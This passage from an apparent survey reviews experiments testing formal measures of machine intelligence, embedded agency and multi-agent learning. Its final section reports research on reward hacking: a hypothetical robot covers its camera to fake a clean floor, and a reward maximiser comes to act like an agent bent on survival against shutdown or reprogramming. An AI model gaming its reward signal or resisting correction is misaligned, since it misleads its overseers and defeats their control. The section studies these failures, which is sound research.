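Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent:

- Random chooses every action with equal probability.
- Freq records the average reward after each action, ignores observations, and usually repeats the best action.
- Q(0) is basic Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action after each observation.
- Q(λ) also passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions.
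- HLQ(λ) is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning to predict percepts from recent history and simulating randomly chosen futures.

Each test used 10,000 sampled programs, except those of MC-AIXI, which was too slow for that many. In runs of 100,000 cycles, the scores increased in the order of the list, with Random at zero and MC-AIXI at the top. The error bars show approximate 95% confidence intervals. Average rewards lie between −100 and +100, so even plain sampling of 10,000 programs leaves an uncertainty of at most about 2 points either way.

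In shorter runs, all the learners scored lower and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, but the order of the others stayed the same. Legg and Veness tried to adjust MC-AIXI to do equally well in short runs but could not. They attribute its slow start to its complex model of the world, which takes a long time to learn. Since the top learner changes with the length of the run, a test should report results for several run lengths.

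A second experiment, with runs of 50,000 cycles, varied MC-AIXI's resources. Simulating more futures consistently raised its score. Using more of the recent history seemed to stop helping at a depth of 8, although the error bars were too wide to be sure.

The agents ranked in the expected order, which Legg and Veness take as a sign that the theoretical measure behaves sensibly when approximated. They do not claim that an experiment could prove a test of intelligence correct. The sampled environments are unlike any familiar task. Those with fewer than 5 symbols were dull, and Legg and Veness found many with about 30 incomprehensible. An environment whose only program has 100 bits would turn up about once in $10^{30}$ draws, so a test of this size can measure how agents do on typical complex programs, but not on a particular complex task such as chess.

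### Reproducing and repairing the test

Vadinský (2018) repeated the experiments in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*. Freq and the three Q-learning agents scored much as they had in 2011, but MC-AIXI did not. Contrary to the original report, changing the number of actions had some effect, though changing the number of possible observations made no qualitative difference. Vadinský judged the test reliable overall but sensitive to its settings, and possibly too simple to reveal differences between agents.

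His doctoral thesis, *An Analysis of the Presumptions of Intelligent Behaviour of Computer Systems*, examines the sampled programs. About 17% of them return random rewards whatever the agent does. The program `,%..`, for example, reads the action, replaces it with a random symbol, and writes that symbol as reward and observation. The original filter would keep this program because it contains instructions to read and to write. Such programs give every agent an expected reward of 0, so they shrink the differences between agents' expected scores by 17% without changing the agents' order. A tester needs about a fifth more programs to reach the same certainty than if the sample contained none of them.

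At least 74% of the programs contained pointless code, which takes time to run and makes a program's length a poorer guide to complexity without changing how the environment behaves. Vadinský improved the filters for both problems. Saving intermediate results cut the running time by 30%, and stopping runs once their scores had settled saved more than another 40%. He also added a minimum program length, which makes the test harder and less dependent on the reference machine. But this moves the test away from Legg and Hutter's definition, because it removes the environments that the definition weights most heavily.

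Later work ran newer learners through the test. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) compares Q-learning with two methods that train a neural network to choose actions directly. All three reached similar scores with enough training but differed widely after short training. In *Vyhodnocení agenta SARSA v testu algoritmického IQ*, Kurek found that SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that takes its own exploratory moves into account, scored lower than Q-learning. He had expected this and counts it in favour of the test. In *Implementace agenta Dyna-Q do testu algoritmického IQ*, Marek tested Dyna-Q, a version of Q-learning that also practises on a learned model. It did better with less of this practice, but he warned that his evaluation was too limited to be conclusive.

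Researchers were still using the test in 2025 and 2026. In *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Dvořák (2025) extended it to learners that store their estimates in a neural network instead of a table. In his master's thesis on the same subject, *Vyhodnocení agentů hlubokého Q-učení pomocí testu algoritmického IQ*, Dvořák reports that two such learners placed near the top of all agents tested so far and that he found no significant difference between the two network designs.

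In *Analýza obtížnosti prostředí v testu algoritmického IQ*, a thesis submitted in June 2026, Štipl measured how difficult the sampled environments are. He searched for programs that solve them and calculated the Levin complexity of each solution, which combines its length with the logarithm of its running time. Across 5,715 environments and 14 agents, difficulty and performance had a correlation of −0.23. Agents tended to do worse in environments harder by this measure, but difficulty accounted for only about 5% of the variation in their results.

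Štipl also found that environments of below-median difficulty determine 70% of the original score. His alternative score gives each of the 13 difficulty levels he observed the same weight, about 7.7%. It separated the agents significantly better than the original score on only one of the two machines he used to search for solutions. Weights based on difficulty would have an infinite sum over all environments. Their sum is finite in a finite sample, but the weight of each level depends on how many levels the search finds.

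### A test that can stop at any time

A test that uses a fixed sample of environments spends as much time on those that are far too easy or too hard for an agent as on those that reveal something about its ability. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed an "anytime" test, which can be interrupted at any point and becomes more accurate the longer it runs. It begins with simple environments and short sessions, then moves to more complex environments when the agent succeeds and simpler ones when it fails. The test yields the most information near the limit of the agent's ability, because an outcome with even odds provides a full bit, while one that can be predicted with 95% certainty provides only about 0.29 bits on average.

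The environments must be balanced, meaning that random play has an expected reward of 0 in each. The Two Coins Game is not balanced, because a random guess wins a third of the time. A reward of 2/3 for a correct guess and −1/3 for a wrong one would balance it. With fair coins, always guessing 1 then earns an average of 1/6 per cycle. AIQ guarantees only that random play scores 0 on average over an environment and its mirror image, so either one alone may give high rewards to every agent.

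Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also require that no sequence of actions lead to a permanent "heaven" or "hell" where rewards are the same whatever the agent does. This condition protects agents that explore, and it makes results from different environments easier to combine. But it excludes the two buttons that fix all later rewards, so a high score is not evidence that an agent avoids irreversible mistakes.

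The test runs in real time, since an agent that needs a year for each action is of little use. But time limits can reward agents for acting quickly rather than well. Schaul and colleagues describe "hyperactive" agents that accumulate small rewards by making a huge number of random moves. In a balanced environment, each random move has an expected reward of 0, so making more of them does not raise the expected total.

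Adapting the difficulty also makes comparisons less direct, because two agents of different ability soon face different environments. The tester then loses the benefit of pairing and needs a reliable measure of complexity to put their results on the same scale.

### Twenty people and a Q-learning program

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tested a simplified version of the anytime test that did not adapt its difficulty or take speed into account. Each environment had 3 to 9 cells connected by possible moves. Two figures called Good and Evil moved through the cells in a repeating pattern, with Good leaving positive rewards and Evil leaving negative ones. The player could see all the cells but had to work out which figure was which and predict where Good would go. The test used seven environments, with sessions of 20 to 80 steps and 350 steps in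 total. The researchers expected it to take a person about 20 minutes.

Twenty students and staff of a university department took the tests, and a standard Q-learning program took the same 20 tests. The program averaged a reward of 0.259 per step, with a standard deviation of 0.122 between tests. The people averaged 0.237, with a standard deviation of 0.150. The difference was not significant ($F_{1,19} = 0.461$, $P = 0.506$).

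With 20 people, this result is quite uncertain. The reported $F$ implies a standard error of about 0.032 for the paired difference, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a lead of about 0.05 for the people to a lead of about 0.09 for the program. If the true difference were 0.022, a study would need about 175 people for that difference to reach two standard errors. Still, even at the end of the interval that most favours people, they have only a small lead over a program that fills in a table of estimated rewards and can do nothing outside such tasks.

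Insa-Cabrera and colleagues do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and conclude that the test is probably not general enough. If a test ranks university researchers level with this program, its scores cannot represent general intelligence on a common scale. A test may still rank people against each other, or programs against each other, but fail to compare people with programs.

Some of the program's success came from the set-up. The researchers chose its two main settings by trying 400 combinations, each in 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps, or four billion steps in total. The program also started each environment with a blank memory, which the people could not do. The environments were much simpler than the theory allows, because Good and Evil never reacted to the player. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns of this kind suit algorithms better than people. The researchers doubted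 that longer sessions would help the people, who already found some of the more complex patterns very difficult. Q-learning, however, improves with many repetitions.

The test defined a task's complexity as the compressed length of the pattern that Good and Evil followed. Rewards fell as complexity rose, with a correlation of −0.257 for the people and −0.444 for the program. The test could therefore grade its tasks by difficulty to some extent, even though it did not measure the ability its designers had in mind.

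### AIXI and its rivals in a maze

Reward tests can also show how the learners with long-run guarantees behave over a few hundred cycles. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) ran approximations of several of these learners in a 10-by-10 maze of tiles. The agent starts in a corner and can sense only whether each neighbouring tile is a wall. It receives a reward of −1 for walking over an empty tile and −10 for bumping into a wall. A dispenser on one tile gives 100 with probability 0.75, so the best policy is to find it and stay there, which earns an average of 75 per cycle. They ran each configuration 50 times.

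Even in this small world, the set of hypotheses had to be restricted. A 6 by 6 grid in which each tile is either empty or a wall has $2^{36}$ possible layouts, about 70 billion. In the first version, the agent was therefore given the maze layout and was uncertain only about which of the 100 tiles held the dispenser. In the second, it learned about each tile separately and was also uncertain about the walls, the number of dispensers and how often they gave a reward.

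The approximation of AIXI did significantly better in the second version, although it started out knowing less. Greater uncertainty gave it more reason to explore and made it less likely to get stuck. The uncertainty also made its rewards more variable, since the agent sometimes left a dispenser to look for a better one. In both versions it had practically stopped exploring after about 150 cycles.

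Thompson sampling did worse than AIXI here, even though it is asymptotically optimal in mean and AIXI is not. It draws a possible location for the dispenser, goes there and waits for a whole planning horizon, so it searches slowly. AIXI keeps moving because each empty tile makes the unvisited ones more likely to hold the dispenser. The short planning horizon of six cycles also hurt Thompson sampling more than it hurt AIXI. Even without walls, only 28 of the 100 tiles are within six steps of the starting corner, and an agent that draws a location farther away can't plan a route to it.

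Every agent's short horizon departs considerably from the theory. With the discount of $\gamma = 0.99$ that Aslanides and colleagues used, half the weight lies beyond the next 69 cycles, and the first six account for only about 6%. The agents planned by simulating 600 possible futures per action, and looking much farther ahead would have taken too much computing time.

Other agents in the experiments sought information instead of reward. One tried to reduce its uncertainty about which environment it was in. In an illustrated run of the second version, this agent found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had explored more than 90% of the maze by cycle 440. Two others sought percepts they considered improbable. In the first version, they stayed at the dispenser after finding it because its random payments never became predictable. Each payment has an entropy of 0.81 bits, but the payments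 carry no information about the environment once the dispenser's location and payment probability are known.

An agent that always acts on the simplest hypothesis not yet refuted clearly beat AIXI in a maze where the dispenser gave a reward every time. The hypotheses differed only in where the dispenser was, so Aslanides and colleagues ranked them by tile position, starting from the agent's corner. The winning agent therefore searched nearby tiles first, while AIXI gave all tiles equal weight and often went deep into the maze before it had checked those close by. The advantage came from this ranking and might have disappeared if the dispenser had been in the far corner.

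The result also depended on whether the agents had the same number of simulated futures or the same computing time. Each simulated future takes AIXI longer to compute because it plans in a mixture of all the environments, while Thompson sampling plans in one sampled environment at a time. AIXI's lead was smaller when both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and a horizon of ten cycles than when both had 600 simulated futures and a horizon of six.

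## When the agent is part of the world that scores it

In the tests on actual programs, an agent could guess symbols or cross a maze, but it could not affect the computer that ran it. The same separation holds in the mathematics, because the probability of a percept, $\mu(e_k \mid h_{<k} a_k)$, depends on the agent only through its actions. A tester can therefore replace one learner with another and leave everything else unchanged. Without this separation, it is unclear what it means for two learners to face the same environment.

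In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. A physical agent is less isolated. Heat can corrupt the memory that holds its program, other agents can study or copy it, and it may be able to reach the wire that carries its reward.

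### Environments that respond to what an agent would do

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, study environments that react to what an agent would do as well as what it does. The percept in such an extended environment is a function $\mu(\pi, h)$ of both the agent and the history, so the environment can run the agent's program on any history, including one that never occurred. The diagonal environment that defeats a computable policy also runs a program, but it is an ordinary environment because it runs the same program whichever agent is playing, rather than the program of the agent currently in it.

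Their Tempting Button example shows how this changes the best policy. In each cycle there is a button with probability 1/4. When there is one, pressing it earns 1 and not pressing it earns −1. When there is none, the agent's action doesn't matter. The environment instead simulates what the agent would have done with a button present, and gives −1 if it would have pressed and 1 if it wouldn't. An agent that presses every button averages

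$$\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac34 \times (-1) = -0.5,$$

while one that never presses averages $+0.5$. Yet each press, taken alone, earns a reward and has no later cost. Over 100,000 steps, three standard learning programs averaged between −0.45 and −0.50, and a fourth averaged −0.24. An agent that pressed half the time at random would average 0, so all four did worse than a coin toss.

Alexander and colleagues define a score $\Upsilon_{ext}$ in the same way as Legg-Hutter intelligence, but sum over extended environments whose total reward lies between −1 and 1. They argue that an agent needs to consider its own hypothetical behaviour to do well on average, so the score should measure self-reflection.

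The new score can separate agents that behave identically in every ordinary environment. Suppose one agent always takes action $a$, and another does the same unless it has already taken $b$, in which case it takes $b$ again. The second agent never takes a first $b$, so both agents have the same Legg-Hutter intelligence. But an extended environment can start by simulating what the agent would do if it had already taken $b$, and give a reward of 1 only if the agent would choose $a$. The first agent then scores 1 and the second 0.

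This difference probably does not reflect ability. The same doubt applies to a modification that Alexander and colleagues call the reality check. A modified agent checks the history it receives and, if it finds an action it would not have taken, repeats its first action from then on. In real runs, it acts exactly as the original agent does.

The reality check helps in an environment that rewards the agent for acting as it would have if all earlier rewards had been 0. Most learners respond to rewards, so a history with its rewards set to 0 soon contains an action the learner would not have chosen. The simulated copy then freezes on one action, and the agent can easily learn to take that action for reward. When Alexander and colleagues combined this environment with the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the reality check significantly improved the results of two standard learners. The improvement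 came mainly from making the environment simpler, so it is weaker evidence of self-reflection than the name of the score suggests. Whether the reality check raises $\Upsilon_{ext}$ overall depends on the reference machine.

Two agents can still be compared in extended environments if "the same environment" means the same rule $\mu(\pi, h)$. The tester needs access to both programs, and copies of an agent with the same training must act identically, since otherwise a simulated copy would not show what the real agent would do. Rewinding an ordinary environment cannot replace simulation, because the agent would remember its first attempt. The definition of $\Upsilon_{ext}$ also requires an environment to respond identically to all programs that compute the same agent, so it excludes environments that react to a program's running time or to comments in its source code.

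### Damage to the agent's own hardware

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 0.5 per cycle at low speed and 1 at full speed. Each cycle at full speed has a 1% chance of overheating the chip that stores its program, after which the robot earns nothing. In a simulation that leaves out the heat, the fast policy beats the slow one by 1,000 to 500 over 1,000 cycles. On the real robot, the fast policy has an expected total of

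$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots \approx 100,$$

so the slow policy wins by 500 to 100.

The tester can repair this comparison by including the heat in the environment's program, which makes burning out an ordinary trap. This works only if the tester knows what causes the damage and the damage depends only on the robot's actions. If longer computation also heats the chip, two agent programs that choose the same actions may fail at different times. The policy alone then no longer determines expected reward, so the tester has to compare programs on specified hardware.

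An online debate considered whether a robot controlled by AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on the running time and length of its programs, could understand such damage. Critics pointed out that AIXI's formula calculates all future actions by the same maximization, which leaves out the possibility that something might change how AIXI chooses. AIXI could learn that signals in a chip match its own calculations, but it would not give up any reward to protect the chip from cosmic rays. If the robot's designers let AIXItl's outputs rewrite its program, the robot might stop running AIXItl after the first cycle, and the theorems about AIXItl would no longer apply.

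Defenders replied that AIXI's class contains environments that ignore the agent's actions from some cycle on and let another program control the robot. AIXI could then treat damage as a loss of influence and try to prevent it. Critics objected that no computable environment can contain an exact copy of AIXI, so these hypotheses need an approximation of it and may have long programs with little weight. They added that these hypotheses would have to become probable before the first change to the robot's program, when the agent has no data about such changes. The warehouse robot likewise has no data about burning out before it happens. Several participants accepted that this is the general problem of traps, which affects all learners.

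Another reply was that the fault lay in the connection between AIXItl and the robot. One participant proposed saving a backup of AIXItl, running each output as a temporary program for the robot, and then restoring the backup. This lets the robot rewrite its code for a while, but it works only if nothing can damage the backup or the mechanism that restores it. The proposal also shows that a robot's score depends on both the learner and its connections. To compare two learners, a tester has to give them the same connections, and a bad choice of connections may make both fail.

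Wyeth and Hutter analyse a more direct attempt to put AIXI inside its world. Their "joint AIXI" treats actions and percepts as one sequence and predicts both with Solomonoff's universal mixture $\xi_U$. The agent's own actions then count as evidence, so a hypothesis that predicted them well gains weight even if it predicts percepts no better than other hypotheses.

This can prevent the model from learning a very simple environment, in which the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that the joint model assigns to the percepts approaches 0 as the number of steps grows. AIXI's usual mixture always assigns those percepts at least the environment's prior weight, which would be 1/16 for a complexity of 4 bits.

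The actions in this proof come from an incomputable sequence chosen to make the model fail. Joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence, so the theorem removes a guarantee but does not show that the agent behaves badly. Rescaling the next-symbol probabilities so that they add up to 1 restores part of the guarantee. The model then learns to predict every deterministic environment in the class, whatever the actions, as long as the interaction continues. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

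A more radical proposal by Orseau and Ring treats the agent as a collection of bits on the environment's tape. To compare two agents, a tester would write one or the other onto the tape and let the world run. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. The tester would also have to decide which later bits, if any, still count as the agent.

### Other learners and the grain of truth

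Other learners in the world do not by themselves prevent a comparison. For each player, the game and the other players together form a subjective environment. Wyeth and colleagues show that this environment's percept probabilities, given the player's history, do not depend on the player's policy. A tester can therefore replace one player without changing the environment, provided the other players use fixed programs and start without memories of earlier runs. The other players may still react to what the new player does, as any environment may.

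Many guarantees for learners assume that the true environment is among their hypotheses. AIXI considers all computable environments, but AIXI itself is incomputable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI may not be among its hypotheses. Two AIXIs that play against each other could therefore both lack the correct hypothesis. Their beliefs would then lack a grain of truth, which the guarantees for Self-AIXI and AIQI also require. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs over that class.

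A small class of policies illustrates the problem. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose two players earn 0.6 each if both cooperate and 0.2 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 1 and the other player 0. For each cycle $t$, the class contains a policy that cooperates until $t$ or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. It also contains a policy that cooperates unless the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these policies the other uses, some policy in the class is a best response. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that adding "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, breaks this property.

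Their solution uses a reflective oracle, which can answer questions even about programs that consult it. A question $(T, x, p)$ asks whether program $T$, given input $x$, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. If $\lambda$ denotes the program's output probabilities when it uses the oracle $O$, then

$$\lambda(1 \mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 1, \qquad \lambda(0 \mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 0.$$

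In all other cases, the oracle may answer at random, which avoids a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes or no would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed.

A player can use the oracle to choose between actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with optimal values $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$. It considers a program that outputs 1 with probability

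$$\frac{V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1}{2}$$

and asks whether this exceeds 1/2. With values of 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the answer is yes and the player chooses $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the oracle may randomize, and either choice is optimal. The best responses are therefore themselves programs with access to the oracle, and belong to the same class as the policies they respond to.

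Leike and colleagues also show how to approximate a reflective oracle. An algorithm can build tables of approximate answers to more and more questions, check each table for consistency, and backtrack when no consistent extension exists. Each answer eventually stops changing, so the oracle is limit computable. Wyeth and Hutter consider the resulting version of AIXI an excellent approach to embeddedness, mainly because a program can approximate it and give a provisional answer at any time. But the model still assumes unlimited computation, so it does not address problems like the overheating chip.

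Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players who know the repeated game they are playing approach an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain $\varepsilon$ or more by changing policy. They note that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved this case correctly. If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth does not guarantee this. In matching pennies, the first player wins when two coins show the same side and the second wins when they differ. Leike and colleagues choose dogmatic priors that make the first player repeat $\alpha\alpha\beta$ forever and the second always play $\alpha$. Their average rewards are 2/3 and 1/3, although either could earn 1 by switching. The first player earns more because of the two priors, not because it learns better.

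Players that use Thompson sampling avoid this outcome. In every computable game, the probability that a given player is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response approaches 1. Their reward still depends on which equilibrium they reach, which depends on their priors and on chance. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out, constant defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so two Thompson samplers may end up with 0.2 each instead of 0.6. A ranking based on such games therefore needs a specified set of opponents and many runs.

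### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* places the agent inside its own hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes a "universe" that generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent is uncertain about its own policy, and its choices can be evidence about similar agents.

This matters when an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. If the agent treats the copy's move as fixed, defecting always earns more, 1 instead of 0.6 if the copy cooperates and 0.2 instead of 0 if it defects. An embedded agent instead treats its own move as evidence about the copy's move. If it expects the other player to make the same move with probability $q$, its expected reward is $0.6q$ for cooperating and $0.2q + (1-q)$ for defecting, so cooperating is better when $q$ is above 5/7. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter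 program than one with two unrelated agents, so a universal prior gives more weight to hypotheses in which agents are similar.

The paper proves that embedded agents approach a state in which each agent's policy is nearly a best response to its beliefs about the universe, including the agent itself. The result assumes a grain of truth, and the paper uses reflective oracles to satisfy this assumption for a class containing all computable universes. However, a best response to an agent's own beliefs does not guarantee a high reward, because those beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never takes.

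The choice of opponent can also reverse the ranking:

| Policy | Reward against its own copy | Reward against a fixed cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Always defect | 0.2 | 1 |

Against a fixed cooperator, a defector earns more reward than another cooperator would, and both policies face the same ordinary environment. When each policy plays a copy of itself, the cooperator earns more. This environment is an extended one, because replacing the agent also replaces its opponent. Both comparisons are valid, but the first suits an agent that will meet strangers, and the second suits a program that many people will run.

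### Control of the reward signal

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers agents that can change their own inputs through a "delusion box". An agent that maximizes reward would replace its inputs with whatever indicates maximum reward, regardless of the effect on the outside world, because its objective depends only on the signal it receives (short article: *delusion box*).

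Suppose a cleaning robot receives 1 in every cycle in which its camera shows a clean floor. An honest robot keeps the floor clean 60% of the time. Another spends 20 unrewarded cycles fixing a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens and then stops cleaning. Over 1,000 cycles, they have these results:

| Robot | Reward frequency | Share of cycles with a clean floor |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans the floor | 0.60 | 0.60 |
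| Covers the lens | 0.98 | close to 0 |

The ranking by reward is the reverse of the ranking by cleanliness. Covering the lens yields more total reward than cleaning in any run longer than 50 cycles. With discounting, it has the higher value if $\gamma^{20} > 0.6$, which requires $\gamma$ above about 0.975. An agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ would keep cleaning because it discounts later reward too heavily to prepare to cover the lens, and an agent that is bad at planning might never discover that option. Good behaviour in a test may therefore result from a short horizon or a lack of skill.

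Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent's code is part of the environment, which can read and change it. They conclude that, under reasonable circumstances, a reinforcement learner then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. The robot with the covered lens, for example, already receives the maximum reward, so the state of the floor no longer affects its reward. It can lose reward only if someone removes the photograph, switches the robot off or changes its program.

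The calculation of expected reward is still correct for the actual environment, which includes the camera and the photograph. Legg and Hutter's framework defines success as reward, so the second robot is successful by that definition. A reward frequency of 0.98 is evidence of clean floors only if the robot could not have produced the signal without cleaning them.

A tester can fix the comparison by recording the state of the floor separately and ranking the robots by that record. This assumes that the record measures the intended task and that neither robot can influence it. The robots still pursue the same reward, so the second one still gains by covering its lens.

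*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes changing the agent's goal so that its utility depends on its model of the environment instead of on its inputs. A robot that knows the photograph is hiding a dirty floor then gains no utility from the photograph. This requires an accurate model, but the article points out that an agent with a bad model has simpler ways to fail, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. Because each agent's utility depends on its own model, two agents being compared can both report high utility while the floor is dirty, so the tester still needs a separate record of the floor's condition.

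Ring and Orseau compare four kinds of agent, and only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves entirely as expected. An agent learns little about the world from inputs it writes for itself, so the knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to stay in a delusion box. It also has no reason to clean the floor unless it learns something by doing so.
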